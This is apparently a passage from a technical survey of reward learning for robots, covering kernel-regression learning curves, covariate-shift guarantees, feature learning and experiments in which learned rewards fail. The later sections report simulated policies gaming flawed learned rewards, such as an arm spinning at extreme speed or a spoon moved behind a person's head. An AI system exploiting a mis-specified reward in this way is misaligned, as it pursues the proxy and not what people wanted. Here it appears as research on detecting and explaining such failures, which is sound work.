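Bordelon and Pehlevan also used recordings of about 20,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex. They applied a rotation that mixed all the responses, which changed every feature but not the kernel. Learning was exactly as accurate as before. In a model of this kind, features affect predictions only through the similarities they produce.

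More ratings can also make a reward model worse. With the kernel that has 100 equal modes and ratings with a noise variance of 0.1, a model that assumes noiseless ratings has a predicted error of 0.60 after 50 ratings and 1.00 after 90, which is as bad as having no ratings. If the model assumes the correct noise variance, the error falls from 0.57 to 0.32 over the same range. A missing feature can have the same effect as unmodelled noise. Canatar and colleagues show that any part of the true reward the kernel can't express acts as noise on the rest. So if the paint on a jar affects the reward but isn't recorded as a feature, the model could also learn the effect of force less accurately.

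With several features, the number of modes roughly indicates how many ratings a person must supply. Bordelon and colleagues consider a squared exponential kernel with normally distributed inputs in $d$ dimensions, which has $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$ modes of degree $k$. In an experiment with 20 dimensions, a long length scale and little noise, the error dropped sharply at about 20 examples and again at about 210, which are the numbers of modes of degree one and two. These sharp drops disappeared with heavier regularisation.

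A function of five fingertip forces has one constant mode, five modes of degree one and 15 of degree two. Six ratings could therefore roughly determine one baseline and a linear trend for each finger. Representing a preferred force, neither too weak nor too strong, also requires the degree-two modes, which brings the total to 21 modes. The box experiment succeeded with six ratings, but the robot chose which grasps to ask about and needed only one good grasp, whereas the theory assumes randomly drawn examples and measures the error over all of them. The theory also takes the kernel as given, so its learning curves leave out any error from fitting the length scales to the same few ratings.

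### What changes with a new object

A new object changes which inputs occur. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021), the same three researchers extend their formula to this case. The key quantity is an overlap matrix, calculated from the distribution $\tilde p$ of inputs on the new object:

$$\mathcal{O}_{ij}=\int \tilde p(o)\,\phi_i(o)\,\phi_j(o)\,do.$$

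For the old object, this is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. A diagonal entry above 1 means that the pattern is larger for the new object, so a mistake about it adds more error than it would for the old one.

Suppose tilt in the firmness and levelness example now varies continuously, with a variance of 1 on the old object. The first person's error on that object after six ratings was 0.078. With the same ratings and reward model, the error rises to 0.23 on a new object where tilt has twice the standard deviation, which makes the diagonal entry for tilt 4. The error falls to 0.04 on an object where tilt has half the standard deviation and the entry is 0.25.

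A changed object can therefore be easier than the original. Canatar and colleagues confirmed this with 1,000 images of 8s and 9s. They used the formula to search for mixtures of test images that would lower or raise the error, then trained neural networks and found that the errors rose and fell as predicted. However, they reweighted images from the same collection, so every test image could have appeared in training.

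The formula does not help with a feature that never varied in training, such as the weight of the paper cups, because that feature's effect on the reward cannot be learned from the rated grasps.

### How much the old and new inputs must overlap

Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, give guarantees that hold for every reward function of limited complexity, instead of a typical result for one. They assume that the true reward of each input stays the same and that no input is more than $B$ times as common on the new object as on the old:

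$$\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}\le B\quad\text{for every }o,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the densities of inputs on the old and new objects. If the kernel has only $D$ modes with non-zero eigenvalues, the squared error on the new object is at most about

$$c\,\sigma^2\,\frac{BD\log n}{n},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If the eigenvalues shrink as $j^{-2\alpha}$, the bound is proportional to $(\sigma^2B\log n/n)^{2\alpha/(2\alpha+1)}$. In both cases $B$ divides the number of ratings. If 5% of the rated grasps used more than 8 N but half the grasps of a new object do, $B$ is at least 10, and 27 ratings may be worth only 2.7. Ma and colleagues prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithm.

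The condition fails for the full two-litre bottle, which needs forces that no rated grasp used. At those forces $p$ is zero and $q$ is not, so no finite $B$ exists. A missing feature, such as whether the paint on a jar is wet, can break the other assumption, that the true reward of each input stays the same.

Ma and colleagues also prove a result under a weaker condition, which limits only the average squared ratio, $\mathbb{E}_p[(q/p)^2]\le V^2$. Their method gives more weight to old ratings of grasps that resemble grasps of the new object, and caps the weights so that no single rating dominates. A robot could estimate these weights from unrated grasps of the new object, which take no human effort.

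This weaker condition is still strict. If a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread on both objects, and its mean differs by $\delta$ standard deviations, then $V^2=e^{\delta^2}$. That is 2.7 for a difference of one standard deviation, 55 for two and about 8,100 for three. If the mean is the same but the variance at least doubles, $V^2$ is infinite. The guarantee therefore gives no finite bound for the object whose tilt has twice the standard deviation, and so four times the variance, even though the typical-case formula gives a predicted error of only 0.23.

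Overlap is also a crude measure of similarity because it ignores the kernel. If all the old cups weighed exactly 0.10 kg and the new one weighs 0.11 kg, their inputs don't overlap at all. But with a kernel length scale of 0.2 kg, that difference would reduce the covariance by only about 0.1%. So when $B$ is infinite, these theorems offer no guarantee, but transfer may still succeed.

The best penalty $\lambda$, which controls how much the ratings are smoothed, gets smaller as $B$ grows. In a Gaussian process, the noise variance plays the part of $\lambda$, but it is normally fitted to the old ratings, which contain no information about $B$. Ma and colleagues also construct cases where forcing the estimate to be as simple as the true reward keeps its error above a fixed level, while ridge regression with a suitable penalty keeps improving.

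All these bounds are for numerical ratings. *Towards a Unified Analysis of Kernel-based Methods Under Covariate Shift* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2023) extends the analysis to other ways of fitting a model, including likelihood-based classification. Likelihood-based classification is closer to learning from comparisons, where the model fits the probability of each answer.

### The cost of an extra feature

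The number of ratings needed to cover the feature space grows quickly with the number of features. Suppose each feature's range spans four length scales and is divided into four cells. A rating gives useful information mainly about its own cell. One feature has four cells, two have 16, and five have $4^5=1{,}024$. Six ratings can cover all the cells of one feature, but at most 0.6% of the cells of five.

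The count is pessimistic because it lets the reward in each cell differ freely from the rest. A linear kernel needs far fewer ratings because it fits one trend across all the cells. Automatic relevance determination also helps when few features matter. In the largest objectworld test, if each distance spanned four length scales, ignoring the 22 irrelevant distances would cut the number of cells from about $2.8\times10^{14}$ to 16. But a handful of ratings may not be enough to identify the two distances that matter.

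### The saving from a known symmetry

A designer can also reduce the number of cells by building in a known invariance, as in the kernel that ignores the order of two fingers. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) shows that if a finite set of $|G|$ transformations leaves the reward unchanged, each example is worth $|G|$ examples. Two interchangeable fingers therefore double the value of every rating. Five could multiply it by $5!=120$, but a thumb isn't interchangeable with the other fingers.

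*On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (Bietti, Venturi and Bruna, 2021) shows that an invariant kernel always helps, but that the gain approaches the full factor, the number of transformations, only as the sample grows. Counting cells gives an idea of why. If the order of five features doesn't matter, the 1,024 cells fall into 56 groups, which reduces the count by a factor of about 18. The factor is below 120, the number of possible orders, because many cells contain repeated values, and swapping equal values produces the same cell. With 100 cells per feature, repeats are rarer and the factor is about 109.

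A continuous symmetry saves more, because it removes a whole dimension. If the position of a grasp around a round jar makes no difference, the model can ignore that angle, and 1,024 cells become 256. Tahmasebi and Jegelka prove that the error shrinks in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M}/G)}{n}\right)^{s/(s+d/2)},$$

where $s$ measures the smoothness of the reward, $d$ is the number of dimensions left after removing the symmetry, and $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{M}/G)$ is the volume of the remaining space. With $s=3$, a tenfold cut in error takes about 68 times as many ratings in five dimensions and 46 times as many in four. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate.

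These savings depend on the new object having the same symmetry, which a mug with a handle on one side does not.

### When a policy chooses the inputs

Every bound so far is on the average error over a fixed distribution of grasps, but training a policy shifts that distribution towards grasps with high predicted rewards. Suppose a model is perfect on 99% of grasps and scores the other 1% too high by 1. Its average squared error is 0.01, but a policy trained on its scores may end up using only the overrated grasps. If it does, $B$ is at least 100, because those grasps made up only 1% of the original distribution.

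Research on bandit problems covers the learner's choices as well as its predictions. The learner's regret is the total reward it loses by not picking the best action in every round. Srinivas and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, limit this regret through the information gain, the most that $T$ observations can reveal about the reward function:

$$\gamma_T=\max_{o_1,\dots,o_T}\ \tfrac12\log\left|I+\sigma^{-2}K_T\right|.$$

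They bound it using the kernel's eigenvalues. A mode adds noticeably to the information gain only if $T\eta_j$ exceeds the noise variance, so the growth rate follows from counting such modes. A linear kernel has only $d$ modes. The eigenvalues of a squared exponential kernel fall exponentially, which leaves about $(\log T)^d$ modes that count. For Matérn kernels with smoothness $\nu$, Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*, give eigenvalues that fall as $j^{-(2\nu/d+1)}$. The Matérn kernel in the paper cup example has $\nu=3/2$.

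| Kernel | Growth of information gain, ignoring constants | With five features |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | $d\log T$ | $5\log T$ |
| Squared exponential | $(\log T)^{d+1}$ | $(\log T)^6$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=3/2$ | about $T^{d/(d+3)}$ | about $T^{0.63}$ |

*On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili and colleagues, 2020) summarises how these rates limit regret. Srinivas and colleagues proved a bound of order $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ when the reward is a random draw from the Gaussian process, and a weaker bound of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ when it is a fixed function of limited complexity. With five features and the Matérn kernel, the weaker bound is $T^{1.13}$, which is useless because regret can't grow faster than $T$. Later work achieved $\sqrt{\gamma_TT}$ for fixed rewards too. That is about $T^{0.81}$ here, so the average loss per round shrinks as $T$ grows.

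These rates describe the long run and are a poor guide to learning from ten ratings. $(\log T)^6$ eventually grows more slowly than $T^{0.63}$, which favours the squared exponential kernel, but it is larger than even $T$ from four ratings up to about 24 million. For any number of ratings a person could give, which kernel learns faster therefore depends on the constants that the table leaves out.

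The guarantees also rely on continued feedback. If the learner picks a grasp that the model overrates, it receives a low reward and corrects the model. The pestle trial had no such feedback.

### Guarantees for comparisons

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* that comparisons don't need much more data than ratings in the long run, even though a single comparison contains at most one bit. Their algorithm selects pairs of options that both seem good but whose difference in reward is uncertain.

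A comparison gives little information when one option is much better than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if option A is better by 10, the person prefers it 99.995% of the time. If A is better by 12, this rises to 99.9994%, and a few answers cannot distinguish the two cases. Earlier bounds multiplied the whole regret by a constant $\kappa$ that measures this problem. For rewards between −5 and 5, it exceeds 22,000. (This $\kappa$ is unrelated to the threshold in the learning curves.) Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove $\kappa$ from the main term of the bound, because a good learner soon compares options that are almost equally good, where the answers are most sensitive to a difference in reward. But $\kappa$ still multiplies a second term, which matters less as the number of comparisons grows. With 10 or 20 comparisons, that term could easily be larger than the main one, so their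 result doesn't show that comparisons are as good as ratings for a robot with so little feedback.

Pavlovic and colleagues prove a guarantee for policies that take many steps. In each episode, the learner runs two policies from the same starting state, and a person says which attempt was better overall. The person gives no feedback on individual steps. The learner fits the reward to these answers with a kernel version of logistic regression, and separately learns how its actions change the environment. It adds random variation to the estimated reward so that the policies try unfamiliar behaviour. After $K$ episodes of fixed length, the regret grows at most as

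$$K^{\,1-\frac{(\beta-1)^2}{2\beta(\beta+1)}},\qquad \beta=\frac{2\nu}{d}+1,$$

ignoring logarithms and constants. Here $d$ is the number of features that describe the state and action together. The exponent is always below 1, so the policies approach the best possible performance for every Matérn kernel. Pavlovic and colleagues say theirs is the first algorithm with this guarantee for preferences alone.

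The formula also shows that the guaranteed improvement can be slow. With $\nu=3/2$ and one feature, the exponent is 0.775, and halving the bound on the average loss takes about 22 times as many episodes. With five features, the exponent is 0.957, and halving the bound takes about nine million times as many. The formula gives only an upper bound on the loss, so a real learner may improve much faster. Pavlovic and colleagues do not know whether the rate is the best possible.

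Their theorem limits the policies' loss, which the bounds on reward error cannot do. But it assumes that the learner knows the right kernel, that this kernel suits both the reward and the way the environment responds, and that every comparison comes from the same environment. Replacing a box with a pestle changes how the environment responds to the same finger movements. The learner could keep its reward estimate and relearn the rest, but the theorem does not cover that case.

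## Experiments in which the features themselves are learned

Kernel regression theory takes the features as given, and no kernel can make up for a missing feature. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) points out that a neural network can't make up for one either.

A designer could avoid omissions by giving the model everything the robot's sensors record, but then an irrelevant feature is likely to match the labels by chance. Suppose a person marks six grasps as good or bad, and the record contains 100 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with the reward. If these features are independent coin flips, each has a 1 in 32 chance of separating the good grasps from the bad ones perfectly. The chance that at least one does is about 96%. With ten labelled grasps it is still 18%. The experiments below therefore get their features from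 a source other than the few labels used to learn the reward.

### Teaching the robot one missing feature

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), a person directly teaches a robot a feature it lacks. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee across a table, and its only features are the cup's tilt and height above the table. The arm passes over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm aside.

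The robot first checks whether its features can explain the push. It assumes that a person chooses a path $\tau$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R_\theta(\tau))$, where $\theta$ holds the weights on the features and $\beta$ measures how closely the person's choices follow the reward. The push changed neither tilt nor height, so no weights can make the new path better than the old one. The best fit is then a $\beta$ near zero, which would mean the person pushes at random. When the estimate of $\beta$ falls below a threshold, the robot treats this as a sign that a feature is missing.

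It then prompts the person for feature traces. For each one, the person places the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature should be highest, and moves it to a safe distance. The person doesn't have to give any numbers. Since the feature should fall all the way along the path, any two points on it form a comparison. A trace of 39 points, the average length in the experiments, contains 741 pairs, and ten such traces contain 7,410. The program also adds pairs that mark the starts of different traces as equal, and does the same for the ends.

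A small neural network learns the feature from these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry formula with feature values in place of rewards. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the original push. It adjusts the weight of the feature that the push changed most, now the new one, and plans another path.

An expert taught six features on a real robot arm with seven joints. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 states drawn from all those the arm could reach, many of them far from any trace. With ten traces, most learned features closely resembled the true ones. The hardest feature, which penalised passing between two objects, had only roughly the right shape.

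They then compared the method with a neural network that learned the reward from demonstrations, in three tasks with one missing feature each. The demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 points each, but the reward with the taught feature was closer to the true reward at every amount of data tested, up to ten traces or demonstrations. It also produced better paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. The gain therefore came from the kind of data and not the amount, though some of it may also have come from the form of the model, because the true reward was a weighted sum of features, as the method assumes.

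Twelve new users taught three features with ten traces each, by dragging a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer in accuracy to an expert's than to an untrained network's. The resulting rewards still beat those learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. But the experimenters told the users which features to teach, and an expert's pushes set the weights. In the 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues also tested teaching every feature from scratch. This usually beat learning from demonstrations too, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features.

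None of these tests used a new object. In the closest test, the laptop was somewhere it had not been during the traces. The expert first had to give traces with the laptop in several places, because a network can't distinguish a laptop that never moves from a fixed spot on the table.

This was also one of the two features whose learning degraded most when the network received all 36 numbers describing positions and orientations. Ten traces were too few to rule out coincidences among so many inputs, so the researchers used only the positions or only the orientations. An automatic method chose correctly between them about 85% of the time. Teaching a feature directly reduces the problem of irrelevant inputs, but someone may still have to narrow down the inputs first.

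### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always name what bothers them about a robot's movement, so Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, show a person three movements and ask which two are most alike. Someone who wants the robot to stay away from a laptop will probably pair two movements that avoid it, even if one passes it on the left and the other on the right.

A neural network $\phi$ turns each movement into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two movements is $d(\xi_1,\xi_2)=\lVert\phi(\xi_1)-\phi(\xi_2)\rVert^2$. If the person pairs $A$ with $P$ and leaves out $N$, training reduces the loss

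$$\max\big(d(A,P)-d(A,N)+\alpha,\ 0\big),$$

and a second copy of it with $A$ and $P$ swapped. Suppose the margin $\alpha$ is 1, $A$ and $P$ are 0.5 apart, and $A$ and $N$ are 1.2 apart. The loss is 0.3, so training pulls $A$ and $P$ together or pushes $N$ away until the two distances differ by at least 1.

This comes close to asking people for a kernel. A Gaussian process with these features and a squared exponential kernel would give two movements a covariance proportional to $\exp(-d/2\ell^2)$, so people's answers would directly determine how much a rating of one movement affects the predicted rating of another. Bobu and colleagues instead predicted the reward with a second neural network, which they fitted to comparisons showing which movements a person prefers.

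In simulation, a program answered the similarity questions using four true features of an arm's movement, while the learner received 2,037 raw numbers per movement. The researchers tested the learned features on 20 random rewards, with 10 to 190 preference comparisons for each. After 1,000 similarity questions, the method predicted preferences better than every alternative, including networks pretrained on 1,000 preference comparisons. After 100 questions, the version that did best on this arm with more questions was no better than random.

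Giving each method the same number of questions makes it less likely that the gain came from more data. The amount of information can still differ, since choosing one pair out of three conveys up to 1.58 bits and a preference at most one. That probably doesn't explain the result, because networks pretrained on preferences often did worse than a network with random weights. Bobu and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned features that were only correlated with the reward.

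The study with real people tested new users but not new objects. Ten people each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm and then made 100 preference comparisons. The learned features predicted the true ones about twice as well as a random network did. Features learned from nine people worked about as well for the left-out person's preferences as features learned from all ten.

The improvement in predicting preferences was much smaller than in simulation. Some users found it hard to judge similarity when both relevant features changed at once. The only comparison was with a random network, which used no similarity answers, so the study can't show whether the improvement came from better questions or from more data. The experimenters had also told every user which two features mattered, the distances to the table and the laptop. Users who had thought of their own features might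 have agreed less with each other.

### Inferring people's own kernels

The way people continue a pattern also reveals their sense of similarity. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues (2015) showed people part of a plotted curve and asked them to predict the rest. They then looked for the kernel that would make a Gaussian process extrapolate the same way.

One person's curve is not enough to determine a kernel. If it is high at two points, those points may be related, or it may be a coincidence. But if many people continue the same curve and their predictions at the two points tend to be high together or low together, the kernel should give those points a large covariance. Wilson and colleagues therefore treated the predictions as independent draws from one Gaussian process and chose the kernel that maximised

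$$\prod_{j=1}^{W}p\big(\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)}\mid\mathbf{y},k\big),$$

where $\mathbf{y}$ is the visible part of the curve and $\mathbf{y}_*^{(j)}$ is one of the $W$ predictions. They concede that people don't really all share one kernel. In a simulation with a known kernel, a single prediction revealed only its short-range pattern, while several predictions recovered the long-range pattern too.

Twenty people extrapolated six curves in sequence. The inferred kernel had heavier tails than a squared exponential, so people expected points to stay related over longer distances. In another experiment, 40 people continued a sawtooth and a staircase. Many of them extended the sawtooth sensibly, while a Gaussian process with a flexible kernel fitted to the same points soon returned to its prior mean. The reward model's predictions climbed back to zero, but a person who saw the two paper cup ratings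 would probably not draw such a curve.

Wilson and colleagues also collected 200 rankings of seven curves that passed through the same five points. The curve with the highest marginal likelihood was ranked first in 37% of them. People seldom chose curves with shorter length scales, and they penalised overly smooth curves less than the marginal likelihood did. The marginal likelihood itself overestimates the length scale on average when data are scarce, so this doesn't mean that people would choose better length scales. The two paper cup ratings led to a shorter length scale only because they disagreed so sharply.

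These experiments varied curves rather than objects, and none used the inferred kernels to predict a reward. A plotted curve has one input, whereas a reward that depends on five fingertip forces is much harder to sketch. Still, a robot designer could ask a rater to sketch how the reward should change with one feature at a time. The sketches would provide information about forces that no grasp has used, which the ratings cannot provide.

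### Learning from earlier tasks

A robot that has already learned to open drawers and windows may need fewer comparisons to learn about doors. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, test this with a neural network that predicts rewards. Their pretraining looks for starting weights $\psi$ that become good after a small adjustment to any one task:

$$\min_\psi\ \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(\psi-\alpha\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi,\mathcal{D}_i),\ \mathcal{D}_i\big).$$

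Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains the comparisons for task $i$, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model predicts them, and $\alpha$ is the size of the adjustment. The sum measures the loss after the adjustment, so pretraining favours weights that adapt quickly over weights that already fit every task moderately well. For a new task, the program adjusts the pretrained weights to all the comparisons collected so far, starting again from the pretrained weights each time more arrive.

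The model was pretrained on ten simulated tasks and then learned six unseen ones. The number of comparisons it used ranged from 200 for closing a window to 2,500 for sweeping an object into a hole. Almost all the policies reached a success rate near 100%. PEBBLE, which learns each task from scratch, needed about 20 times as many comparisons to do as well.

However, the method used far more data overall. Pretraining took 6,000 comparisons for each of 25 variations of each of the ten tasks, or 1.5 million in total. A program answered them using the true rewards, but a person taking five seconds per answer would need about 2,080 hours. The method therefore saves human effort if the earlier tasks come with known rewards, but this doesn't show that its learned features are better than those another method would get from the same data. Hejna and Sadigh tested one alternative that had the same pretraining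 but kept updating the weights instead of going back to the pretrained ones. It usually beat PEBBLE but did worse than the full method, so the way the reward model adapts also matters.

A person who knew the benchmarks then trained policies for four tasks with 36 to 100 comparisons each. The pretrained model learned to close a window from 64 comparisons, which PEBBLE could not do. On a simpler reaching task, four users gave 48 comparisons each, and the pretrained model did better than PEBBLE for all of them. Its performance began to decline when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward.

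The six simulated tasks changed the goal and often the object too, so they can't isolate the effect of a new object. On a real arm, only the goal position was new, and a program again supplied the comparisons. The arm stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10 to 13 cm for PEBBLE. When it pushed a block, the average error was 19 cm for one goal and 6 cm for the other, compared with 28 and 17 cm for PEBBLE. These averages are better than PEBBLE's, but none met the researchers' own thresholds for success, which were 2.5 cm for reaching and 5 cm for pushing. Hejna and Sadigh expect that learning from scratch would work better if a new task were very different from the earlier ones.

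*Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (Xie, Singh and colleagues, 2018) is more directly relevant to whether reward models generalise to new objects. Its reward model is a classifier that predicts from a camera image whether the robot has succeeded. A person gives the classifier five images of success, such as a fork to the right of a plate. The classifier adjusts its pretrained weights to these images, and the robot earns a reward only when the predicted probability of success is high enough.

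To pretrain the classifier, the researchers photographed pairs of objects in different arrangements. This gave 122 tasks, each with about 25 images of success and 45 of failure. They put the robot arm in a random position in every image so that the classifier would learn to ignore it. A person who gives only five images of a new task can't cover every irrelevant difference, but the classifier has already learned from the earlier tasks which kinds of difference tend not to matter.

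The robot then attempted 20 arrangement tasks with ten pairs of objects, none of which had appeared in pretraining. It succeeded substantially more often with the classifier than with rewards based on the distance between the current image and the examples. One of these distances used features from a network trained on the same images without the success labels, so the classifier's advantage over that method can't be due to more images, though the classifier did have thousands of extra labels. About half the failures on single arrangements came from the planner rather than the classifier. The most common problem was other unfamiliar objects in the scene that the task didn't involve.

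Two simulated tests involved smaller changes from training. In one, a gripper had to form a rope into 30 new shapes. The median error was 0.27, compared with 0.54 for the better of the two image distances and 0.16 for the true reward. In most of the tasks that went badly, the policy had reached rope positions that the classifier wrongly accepted. In the other test, an agent had to walk to a chosen object among familiar objects in new combinations. It succeeded in 78% of 45 trials, compared with 44% and 33% for the two image distances.

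The robot experiment is better evidence about new objects than the test with a single pestle, because it used ten held-out pairs. But it tested only how two objects should be arranged, which usually doesn't depend on their material or weight. Reward models trained on large robot datasets extend the same approach to many more tasks and objects.

### Letting a language model choose the features

A language model trained on large amounts of text about cups, laptops and spilled coffee can suggest features that robot data would not reveal. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to look for features missing from the current reward.

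Their program first finds the robot's best path under the current reward. It gives this path and a person's demonstration to the language model, with a description of the task and the scene, and asks which feature best explains the difference. If the demonstrated path goes around the laptop and the robot's path goes over it, a good answer is the horizontal distance to the laptop. The language model then writes code to compute this feature. The program adds the feature to its list, refits the weights to the demonstrations and repeats the process until the two paths are close enough.

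Peng and colleagues tested the rewards with goals or objects in new positions. They scored each path from 0 (the worst possible under the true reward) to 1 (the best). With new goals, the average scores were 1.00, 1.00 and 0.99 in three small mazes, and 0.90 for a robot arm that had to keep a cup away from a laptop. The demonstrations alone could not have supplied this knowledge, so the gain came from better features, which came from the large amount of text the language model was trained on.

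These simulations made it easier to decide when to stop adding features, because the program measured the distance between the two paths using the true features. A real robot doesn't have the true features, and Peng and colleagues say that a person would ideally judge whether the behaviour is right. That person might accept a reward that works in the demonstrated scene but lacks a feature needed for the next object.

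*Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to remove inputs instead. Given an instruction, the language model marks which parts of the robot's state are irrelevant, and training penalises the reward model for depending on them. In simulation and on a real robot, the method outperformed earlier methods that learn from language and demonstrations, while using up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Those methods also used language, so the improvement can't come only from having instructions.

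Automatic relevance determination can't estimate the relevance of a feature that never varied in the ratings, such as the weight of the paper cups. A language model might still mark weight as relevant, because a full cup slips more easily. But if it wrongly marks weight as irrelevant, training will make the reward ignore weight. *Masked IRL* lists inaccurate masks as a limitation, particularly when instructions are ambiguous.

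The person can also name the feature, so that the method doesn't rely on the language model's guess about what they want. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses spoken or written corrections to specify the features and demonstrations to set their weights. This makes sense because it is easier to say that a cup's weight matters than exactly how much. *GIFT* (2026) aims to carry a person's intent over to new situations.

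## Experiments that make learned rewards fail

The features that a person or a language model supplies may include some that correlate with the reward but don't determine it. A reward model can rely on such a spurious feature and still predict people's preferences well, until a policy finds behaviour for which the feature no longer predicts the true reward. Researchers have deliberately produced this failure and several others, mostly in simulations where they know the true reward.

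### Accurate predictions and bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated tasks: reaching a target with a two-jointed arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. For each task, they took a policy that did it well and replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones, which produced attempts of very different quality. A program then compared every pair of attempts using the true reward. Forty attempts gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140 and 324 gave 52,326. They trained a neural network on the comparisons to learn a reward, then trained a new policy on that reward for a million steps.

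The table shows how often these policies succeeded, averaged over three runs. The figures in brackets are the reward model's accuracy on 1,770 held-out comparisons.

| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 4% (94%) | 5% (96%) | 10% (97%) | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% (89%) | 44% (96%) | 60% (98%) | 99% |
| Scratching | 0% (87%) | 0.3% (92%) | 1% (93%) | 97% |

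With the most data, the learned reward for reaching gave the failed policy a score of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4. The failed policy had therefore learned to score highly on that reward, so poor policy training does not explain these failures.

The failed policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. Among the compared attempts, joint speed correlated slightly with the true reward, and the network gave it a small positive weight. This weight hardly changed the learned reward for ordinary attempts, but the policy could earn a large learned reward by spinning the arm much faster than any of them. The held-out comparisons did not reveal the problem because they came from the same kinds of attempt as the training data.

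In the feeding task, the network's error involved an input feature that does matter, the signed distance from the mouth to the spoon. This distance is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. Nearly all the attempts stayed in front, where a higher value is better, so the network learned that higher is always better. As a result, the policy moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

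Removing features that had no effect on the true reward helped greatly in the reaching task, where performance fell almost linearly as more of them were included. It did not help in the feeding task, because the true reward there depends on the misleading feature. In objectworld, a Gaussian process ignored 22 irrelevant distances, but it was tested on maps generated by the same random process as its training maps, whereas the spinning arm produced speeds far outside its training data.

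Making the network larger gave a steady improvement only in feeding, and only with the largest dataset. With 780 comparisons, larger networks led to worse policies. Tien and colleagues also measured how far two learned rewards were from the true one, using a distance called EPIC, which is zero for equivalent rewards. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training attempts (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the attempts its policy made (0.71 against 0.60).

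The learned reward failed on the scratching task even with more data, a larger network, perfect answers and no irrelevant features. The true reward requires the robot to touch the right area, limit its force and move a minimum distance between touches. The network had all the inputs it needed to learn this rule, but did not learn it. When the researchers added a feature that recorded whether a scratch had happened, performance rose sharply, so this one feature helped more than tens of thousands of comparisons.

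### Inconsistent answers and hidden causes

Tien and colleagues also had the program answer with the random errors that the Bradley–Terry model describes, which changed fewer than 3% of the answers. The resulting reward models were at least as accurate on held-out comparisons as those trained on perfect answers, but they produced far worse policies. The network's training formula assumes exactly this kind of error, so the failure did not come from a wrong model of the noise. More data seemed to make the policies worse, although the share of wrong answers hardly changed. One group of reward models predicted 99.5% of validation comparisons correctly but produced worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

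A missing feature did even more damage. When the reward model had no information about what happened to the food, the policy trained on it succeeded in 4% of attempts. The robot brought the spoon to the person's mouth but spilled the food on the way. With the food features included, success was 97%, higher than the 60% in the table, probably because this test used a larger network. Only the reward model needed this information, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without it.

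A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

### Rewards that absorb the old environment

A reward model learned from demonstrations can mix what a person wants with how the demonstrated object works. Suppose a robot watches someone open a jar. The lid is closed, half open or off, and each turn moves it one stage. The true reward is 1 when the lid comes off and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows another reward that fits the same demonstrations.

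| Lid before the turn | Direction of turn | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Anticlockwise | 0 | 5 |
| Closed | Clockwise | 0 | 0 |
| Half open | Anticlockwise | 1 | 6 |
| Half open | Clockwise | 0 | −5 |

The alternative adds 5 for each stage of progress and subtracts 5 for each stage lost. This is an example of potential-based shaping, which changes a reward $r$ to

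$$\hat r(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, and $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. Here $\gamma$ is 1, and $\Phi$ is −10 for a closed lid, −5 for a half-open one and 0 when the lid is off. Over a whole attempt the additions cancel, except for the difference between the first state and the last. Opening a closed jar therefore always earns 1 under the true reward and 11 under the alternative, however many times the robot turns the lid back and forth. Both rewards have the same best policies, so demonstrations on this jar cannot distinguish them.

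With a bottle whose thread runs the other way, the robot learns to turn the lid clockwise under the true reward. Under the alternative, opening the bottle earns 0 for the first turn and −5 for the second, whereas each attempt to turn the closed lid anticlockwise earns 5, even though the lid doesn't move. The robot would therefore keep trying to tighten the lid for as long as it could.

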